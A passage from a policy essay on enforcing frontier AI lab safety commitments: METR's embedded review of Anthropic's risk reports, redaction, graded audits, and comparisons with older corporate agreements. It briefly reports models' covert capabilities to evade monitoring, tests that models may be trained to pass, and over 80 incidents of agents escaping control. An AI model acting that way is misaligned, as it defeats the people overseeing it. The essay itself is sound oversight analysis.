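| What must follow an adverse finding | No public duty | No public duty | No public duty |
| When access ends | No public date | No public date | No public date |

Anthropic's terms are the best known. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

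Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses a significant amount of free computing on their models, and it turns down donations from frontier lab employees. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A lab therefore can't threaten METR's budget, which is better than the usual arrangement, where a company pays its own assessor.

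But Anthropic can presumably still end METR's access, which the blogger SE Gyges considers decisive. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure of ties that might require an accountant to decline an audit: some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies," and it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff.

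The objection about authority is hard to answer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners, because their power comes from law. Microsoft's Technical Committee had similar legal backing, since a court settlement created it. The objection about independence is weaker, because METR has repeatedly published conclusions that were likely unwelcome to Anthropic.

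METR's review of an Anthropic risk report shows what an adverse finding leads to under a voluntary arrangement. The February 2026 report argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research and development. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR had good material for this judgment, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. But METR had no power to make Anthropic strengthen the case or restrict the models until it did.

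The accord is vaguer about who counts as a checker. Anthropic describes the pledge as working with "independent external auditors or evaluators", so a lab might argue that an evaluator it already works with satisfies it. Companies must also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. In the meantime, each auditor may have to agree with its client on what to measure, which was a weakness of Facebook's early privacy assessments.

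### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

In its next risk report, released in August 2026, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings was low as of July. On October 20, METR published its assessment of that claim, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They did not have employee-like access because Anthropic had engaged them before announcing it.

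Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the skills to cause harm without getting caught. It also argues that severe misalignment is very unlikely to run through a model's behavior unnoticed, and that if it did, safeguards such as monitoring would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. The reviewers relied much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples the company had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence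 suggested.

This is a less comfortable kind of agreement than it first appears, because models keep getting more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2 percent chance that a model could cause a catastrophe if it tried, a 10 percent chance that it is misaligned enough to try, and a 50 percent chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. Treating these as independent, the overall risk is

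0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If a later model is much more capable and the first figure rises to 50 percent, the risk becomes 2.5 percent, 25 times higher, even though the lab's training and safeguards are as good as before. According to METR, Anthropic had good evidence mainly for the figure that is most likely to change.

Anthropic itself had raised its risk rating in the August report, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, though it thought its arguments "likely still support" the earlier rating of very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report also disclosed the filter lapse described in that title, the sort of fact that outsiders cannot learn without the lab's records. Anthropic also had an instance of its model Mythos 5 review the report, with access to internal documents, Slack channels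 and code. Mythos 5 was one of the models whose risks the report assessed, so its review can hardly count as independent.

### Deeper access and heavier redaction

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review and, according to Jurkovic and colleagues, made no redactions. The company was much more cautious about METR's next publications, which drew on far more access. Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

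METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. The estimate depends heavily on which models' benchmark scores are used. Scores for Anthropic's own models gave 1.9, and scores for all developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

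Readers cannot easily judge these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company could redact any non-public information, which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

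The access was still useful, because METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. The public version of the August report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the private text.

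METR agreed in a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. Even when an evaluator can report that a lab may have crossed a threshold, the lab still decides where to set it.

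### Secrecy, security and the answers on offer

Labs give two main reasons for withholding evidence. Some evidence, such as details of a model's dangerous abilities or the defenses around it, could help malicious actors. Some is valuable to competitors, and Anthropic said its November redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If the company is right that faster AI progress is dangerous, publishing its best research methods would increase the danger. Withholding them also protects its commercial interests, and outsiders cannot separate the two motives.

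On November 27 Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. A week later the company refused to provide the unredacted version or the omitted information. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted on the company's behalf that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. A legislature can keep some papers confidential, so the refusal did more than keep the material from the public.

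The worry about leaks is reasonable too, because every outside organization that holds a lab's secrets is another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. In May, they tried and failed to get internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

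METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which lab's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Evaluators can also work on the lab's own equipment, as METR's team at Anthropic does, which reduces the need to copy secrets elsewhere. These measures make it safer for labs to let evaluators in, but they don't help the public judge the evaluators' conclusions.

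Microsoft's Technical Committee could not speak publicly, but it reported to plaintiffs who could go back to court. A lab's evaluators could likewise give an unredacted report to a regulator bound by secrecy and a shorter one to the public. A regulator with legal powers would then have read the evidence, and rivals would learn no more than they do now. Labs would have to trust the regulator to keep the report secure, and they might expect the regulator to use it against them.

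### Proposals for graded audits

The word "audit" can describe anything from reading a company's report to working in its offices for months. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from an audit of limited duration to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. With this scale, readers could see how much confidence a clean result deserves, and a government could ask for a higher level as models become more dangerous.

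METR's own work in 2026 shows why such labels would help. Its October review of Anthropic used one document, and its November assessment used eleven weeks of interviews and internal data, yet a headline could describe either as an independent review that found the risk low. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and then approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to assess whole companies at regular intervals instead of waiting for a release. A standard based on that schedule would better suit incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved unreleased models.

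An audit's quality depends on more than access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, EconoTimes reports. If two competent teams would reach different answers with the same access, a high grade for access may make the audit seem more reliable than it is.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks much of the talk of auditing is premature. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that labs' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a lab may have trained its models to do well on the available tests. Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate open questions as scientists would and publish as much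 of their evidence as possible.

Cotra gives three reasons for publishing it. Labs could copy each other's safety methods, which they now rarely learn about in enough detail. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid development, could help set standards. Others could also check the evaluators' work, making it harder for a lab to choose a friendly evaluator without being noticed. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and notes that METR did not publish the prompts it used in the Hugging Face investigation. Her proposal is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's redactions in November.

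Her objection is persuasive for broad claims such as "the risk is low", and the October review supports it, because METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. The objection is less persuasive for narrower promises, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, which an auditor could check from the company's records without a settled science of loss of control. The minimum standards due in January could require labs to keep those records and let auditors inspect them.

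## Which mechanisms held, and how lab commitments compare

The standards due in January may let auditors see more of what frontier labs do. But in several older agreements, a breach was easy to see and nobody acted on it. Thirteen agreements have enough of a record to compare. The last column is based mostly on elapsed time, because few researchers have counted news stories year by year.

| Agreement | Was the duty measurable? | Who could see a breach? | Who could act, and did they? | What did a breach cost? | What ended the duty? | What happened after coverage fell? |
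|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate targets for 2020 | Yes | The company and readers of its disclosures | Investors and customers, who rarely did | Usually nothing | The target date, or silence | 31% of targets disappeared |
| EU disinformation code, 2018 | Partly | The Commission, mainly from company reports | The Commission, which could not punish withdrawal | Criticism | Each platform's choice | Platforms dropped 31% of measures |
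| Munich election accord, 2024 | No | Mostly the companies | Nobody | Criticism | The end of the 2024 elections | 12 of 27 companies answered a survey |
| Los Angeles benefits agreement, 2001 | Partly | The coalition, if it got reports | The coalition, in one housing dispute | $400,000 in that dispute | Performance or renegotiation | The first wage report came after 13 years |
| Brooklyn promise to hire a monitor, 2005 | Yes | Anyone | Eight groups funded by the developer, which did not | Nothing | Nobody formally ended it | The developer never hired one |
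| Brooklyn housing deadline, 2014 | Yes | Anyone | A state agency, which did not | $1.75 million a month on paper; $12 million in a new deal | Renegotiation | 876 apartments were missing at the deadline |
| Microsoft's protocol manuals, 2002 | Yes, once engineers tested them | A technical committee on site | The plaintiffs and the judge, who did | More years of supervision | A date, which the judge moved twice | Microsoft delivered the manuals |
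| Facebook privacy order, 2012 | Barely | An assessor relying on Facebook's account | The FTC, after news reports | $5 billion | A stricter order | The assessor missed the main problem |
| Facebook privacy order, 2020 | Partly | An assessor told to look for gaps | The FTC, in a case Meta is still fighting | Stricter terms, if the FTC wins | A date in 2040 | The assessor found gaps |
| Meta's housing ads, 2022 | Yes | A reviewer using Meta's totals | The Justice Department, with no published miss to act on | Court action, never tested | A date in June 2026 | Meta met its targets until August 2024; later figures are not public |
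| Volkswagen monitorship, 2017 | Partly | A monitor inside the company | Prosecutors, who extended the term | Longer supervision | The monitor's certificate | The monitor certified the program in 2020 |
| Wells Fargo's growth limit, 2018 | Partly | The Federal Reserve and an outside firm | The Federal Reserve, which did | Lost growth every year | Proof of improvement | The bank met the conditions after seven years |
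| Boeing's deferred prosecution, 2021 | Partly | Mostly Boeing | Prosecutors, after an accident | About $1.1 billion in payments and required spending | A date, until the breach | Poor factory records persisted |

### What went with compliance

Microsoft, Volkswagen and Wells Fargo eventually did what their agreements required, and Meta did so for as long as anyone published its figures. In all four cases, an outsider examined the work and reported to an authority with power over the company. Unlike the state agency in Brooklyn, none of those authorities needed the company to finish a project. Delay also hurt three of the companies, because it prolonged their supervision or kept a restriction in place.

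Who decided how compliance would be tested seems to matter more than whether the company paid the checker. Microsoft and Meta paid their checkers, and so did Facebook in 2012. But Facebook's managers wrote the standard for their own assessment, while Microsoft's committee ran its own tests.

Other features, such as large damages, long terms and exact targets, did little on their own. Brooklyn's housing damages were large and precise, but the only agency that could collect them wanted to keep the developer solvent. Facebook's 20-year order made the eventual fine possible but did not help the assessor find the breach. Meta's advertising targets were about as exact as such targets can be, but the public stopped seeing the results nearly two years before the settlement expired, and no targets apply now.

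A large penalty can fail to deter if enforcement is unlikely. Brooklyn's damages came to about $21 million a year, but with a 1 percent chance of collection, the expected loss would have been only $210,000 a year.

### Rival explanations

Cost matters, but it does not reliably explain which promises these companies kept. Low cost would explain why the Los Angeles developer paid its $1 million for parks in full. But the same developer took 13 years to file a wage report, and the Brooklyn developer never hired a monitor, though either would have cost very little compared with an arena. Microsoft, meanwhile, put hundreds of people to work on its documents despite the expense.

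Other laws explain more of the compliance. Tax-credit rules already required much of the affordable housing in Los Angeles, and European fines were pushing Microsoft in the same direction as the American judge. The best evidence against this explanation comes from Meta. Discrimination law covers housing, job and credit ads alike, but in a small outside test, Meta's system worked noticeably better for housing, the only category with settlement targets.

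The choice of cases is a more serious problem, because researchers and reporters write about famous agreements. These probably get more scrutiny than ordinary ones, so enforcement elsewhere may well be worse. But a company that quietly keeps its word for ten years rarely gets written up. The climate study largely avoids this bias because it followed 1,041 companies regardless of how well known their targets were, but it covers only voluntary promises.

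Public attention returned to Boeing after an accident and to Facebook after a scandal. Both companies had already broken their commitments by then, so the renewed attention explains their punishment but not any compliance. Brooklyn's missed deadline also returned to the news, but the state still did not collect the money it was owed.

All four companies that complied were dealing with the US government, which might have got its way under almost any terms. This possibility is harder to dismiss. Two agreements without a government party help to test it, although both are well known partly because they lasted or were used to win cases.

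### The Bangladesh accord, 2013

Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories in Bangladesh, collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. The following month, global clothing brands and trade unions signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), an agreement from the international union federations IndustriALL and UNI Global Union. According to IndustriALL, it covered 2.5 million workers.

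The brands did not own the factories, so the accord gave them duties they could perform as customers. When inspectors found hazards, a brand had to require its suppliers to fix them by mandatory deadlines. According to IndustriALL, the brand also had to negotiate commercial terms that let suppliers afford the repairs.

The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and in 2016 they brought cases against two brands for allegedly breaking both duties. The brands argued that the tribunal should not hear the claims, but in September 2017 the three arbitrators let the cases proceed. *A Model for Business and Human Rights through International Arbitration* (Desierto, 2017) describes this as the first public decision under the accord's arbitration process.

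Both cases then settled. One brand agreed to pay $2.3 million (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand*). The arbitrators closed the cases in July 2018 (Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Settlement of Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*). By then the brands had met all the settlement terms, according to IndustriALL (2018), and the money was to go to factories for repairs.

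The tribunal required the brands' names to stay confidential, so customers could not punish them. The unions could still enforce the accord because they had their own funds and staff, repair deadlines, and a tribunal to hear complaints. The unions presumably wanted the brands to keep buying from Bangladesh, and making them pay for repairs threatened those orders much less than a boycott would have.

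Because the cases settled, no tribunal decided whether the brands had broken their promises, and a payment does not show that a factory became safe. Brands could also leave the accord without breaching it. The law firm Freshfields points out that when the unions negotiated an updated version, the original signatories had to decide whether to sign again.

### The Stillwater good neighbor agreement, 2000

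Residents near two platinum and palladium mines in Montana made an agreement with the mining company that has lasted more than 25 years. They had sued over a mine's permit in 1992, but the legislature weakened the water law behind their case, according to Northern Plains Resource Council's *The Story of the Good Neighbor Agreement*. When the state approved an expansion of the Stillwater Mine in 1998, they sued again. This time the company negotiated, and in May 2000 it signed a contract with the council and two local affiliates. The groups dropped their pending suit.

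Stillwater Mining Company pays for the oversight, but the residents have a large say in who does it. The *Good Neighbor Agreement* (2000) between the company and Northern Plains Resource Council requires the company to reimburse the groups' costs up to $135,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, through an account run by an agent the groups choose. The company also funds two technical advisers whom the residents choose, according to Climate and Community Institute's *Enduring mining oversight and mitigation through a focused Good Neighbor Agreement*. If the two sides cannot agree on an expert for a joint study, each nominates three candidates and strikes up to two of the other's before a random draw decides.

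Residents can usually enter the mines with 24 hours' notice, take photographs and water samples, and meet employees. Two of their representatives and two from the company sit on each mine's oversight committee. If a committee deadlocks for 120 days, either side can take the dispute further. Courts hear claims that a party failed to perform a definite duty. Arbitrators can settle most other disputes, but their awards bind the company only up to set amounts, such as $1 million a year for disputes over new technology.

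Some duties begin automatically, without anyone having to prove that the company was at fault. The contract sets several trigger levels for water pollution. If nutrients pass the second level, the company must treat the water until they fall back below it, spending up to $500,000 a year. Above the third level, which also covers other pollutants, the clause sets no spending limit.

The contract runs until mining has stopped for good, the company has finished the cleanup and recovered its bonds, and water leaving the mines has returned to its original quality. Either side can end it earlier in certain circumstances, such as when the other fails to correct a breach. The contract also binds new owners, and the mines have changed hands three times since 2000.

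The agreement did not prevent pollution. Nitrogen levels rose in groundwater at one mine, and in 2014 the parties added a plan to monitor and respond to the increase. They revised the water program again in 2023 after finding elevated nitrogen near both mines. These changes extended the company's duties, whereas renegotiation in Los Angeles and Brooklyn mostly eased the obligations there. Residents were still involved in 2025, when the chair of the agreement's task force and its engineer commented on the company's request to change a nitrogen limit (Montana DEQ (2025)).

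The agreement has probably lasted partly because the company keeps needing new permits. Residents can still challenge a permit in court, but the company may then suspend the related parts of the contract, and end them if the suit is unresolved after at least 18 months. Both sides therefore have something to lose by returning to court. JSE Magazine's *Enduring impact*, a promotional article, credits the agreement for the near absence of permit-related delays. If that is true, keeping the agreement may well cost the company less than breaking it. Most of the developers and technology companies, by contrast, had received their main benefit before the hardest duties fell due.

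This oversight takes a lot of work. The Climate and Community Institute describes strain on volunteers, rising engineering bills and an unresolved argument over the cost of closing the mines. Some neighbors think the agreement holds back jobs. The agreement is unique in the mining industry, according to World Resources Institute's *Community Benefits Snapshot*, so few other mining companies seem willing to accept such terms. But the Stillwater and Bangladesh agreements show that private groups can enforce a promise for years without a government as a party, if they have money, access and a forum that will hear their complaints.

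### How the lab commitments rate

| Commitment | Was it measurable? | Who can see a breach? | Who can act, and have they? | What does a breach cost? | What ends it? | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Partly | Readers of company documents | Nobody | Criticism | New regulation | Companies averaged 52% |
| Seoul promise to publish a framework, 2024 | Yes | Anyone | Nobody | Criticism | Publication | 12 of 20 companies complied |
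| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 | Partly | Mostly Anthropic | Anthropic | Criticism | Anthropic's own revision | Anthropic dropped its main promise |
| Frameworks under SB 53 | If the lab writes them precisely | The state, employees and readers | California, which sued OpenAI under other laws | Up to $1 million per violation | The lab can revise them, with reasons | One public complaint |
| EU AI Act duties | Partly | The Commission | The Commission, able to fine since August 2026 | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | A change in the law | Too recent to judge |
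| OpenAI's memorandum, 2025 | Partly | State officials, in part | California, which sued under other laws | No set penalty | Both sides' written consent | Mixed |
| Outside evaluators at labs, 2026 | Partly | The evaluators | Nobody | A critical report | No public date | Useful findings, heavy redaction |

The EU's duties rate highest, because a lab cannot cancel them and a fine could exceed what the lab saves by breaching them. The White House and Seoul commitments most resemble the climate targets, since a company that misses them faces little more than criticism.

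OpenAI's memorandum has the strongest terms of the lab commitments on how it ends, but it gives outsiders little information. By November 2026 OpenAI had told California's investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state obtained the larger figure only after it began investigating the July attack on Hugging Face.

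It helps that two states negotiated with OpenAI. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice has served its own investigative subpoena on the company. In the Microsoft case, states kept parts of the decree in force after the federal government stopped asking for them. Delaware could do the same if California lost interest.

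Labs' own documents can become outdated even if nobody decides to weaken them. OpenAI committed to reviewing its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not updated the framework for 17 months, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). By then, OpenAI had rated its unreleased Astra model "critical" for cyber capabilities, a level for which the framework still specified no safeguards. OpenAI may have reviewed the framework without changing it, and in August it had announced that it would update it, but nobody outside the company could have forced it to do so sooner.

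### A redrafted duty to resource OpenAI's safety committee

The California Attorney General's memorandum requires OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it "reasonably requires". The Safety and Security Committee has a claim to these only because it belongs to the nonprofit, as the clause does not name it. *OpenAI Report Card* therefore overstates the requirement when it says the memorandum obliges the nonprofit to staff the committee properly. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the clause, but the services contract is secret, and outsiders cannot tell what the committee asked for.

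A firmer version of the duty might read as follows. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented:

1. The PBC pays for at least 12 full-time staff who work only for the Safety and Security Committee. The committee hires and dismisses them. They can read the same test logs and incident reports as the PBC's own safety staff.
2. Every quarter, an outside firm chosen by the attorneys general of California and Delaware counts the staff and tests their access. The PBC pays the firm a year in advance through an independent account. The firm sends both states a full report and publishes the staff count and any refusals of access within 30 days.
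3. Either attorney general can ask a court to enforce the duty. If neither acts within 90 days of a reported shortfall, a named public-interest group that takes no money from OpenAI may do so.
4. If more than two posts stay empty, or a refusal of access continues, for 60 days after the firm reports it, a pause begins. The PBC may not release any model more capable than its current products, or start new hacking tests on one, until the firm confirms that the problem is fixed. Security fixes are exempt.
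5. The duty ends when OpenAI stops developing frontier models, or when both attorneys general publish a finding that a law now requires the same thing. Until then, changing the number of posts requires the consent of both states and the committee.

The idea of company-funded, independently chosen staff comes from Stillwater, and the pause works like Wells Fargo's growth limit. The public-interest group is included because BrooklynSpeaks had to rely on an agency that would not act.

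The direct cost would be small for OpenAI. If each post cost $1 million a year and the outside firm charged $3 million, the total would be

12 × $1 million + $3 million = $15 million a year

Leaving every post empty would save $12 million a year. If a pause cost $500 million a month, even one month of it would outweigh that saving unless the chance of triggering it (p × q) fell below

$12 million ÷ $500 million = 2.4%

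That imbalance is also the main drawback. Three vacancies could hold up a product that millions of people want, and the outside firm would have a lot of power over OpenAI's schedule. Critics made a similar objection when the FTC proposed letting an assessor block Meta's new products. The 60 days to fix a problem would reduce the risk of an accidental pause, but qualified people are scarce, and the committee might hire them away from OpenAI's own safety teams. A dozen more people would also have access to the company's secrets.

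OpenAI said its stronger safeguards after the July attack had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Fortune (2026). The clause would not bind competitors, so a pause could help a less careful lab. It also measures staffing and access, not judgment, so a fully staffed office could still miss the next escape.

If OpenAI ignored the pause, someone would have to go to court to enforce it. A forbidden release would be easy to see, but it would be harder to tell whether OpenAI had run a forbidden test. The attorneys general could also agree to weaken the terms, especially if a pause threatened the value of the nonprofit's shares.

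OpenAI has little reason to accept such a clause now that its restructuring is complete. California's lawsuit may give the state another chance to bargain. If the two sides settled and the judge made the clause a court order, OpenAI could be held in contempt for breaking it.
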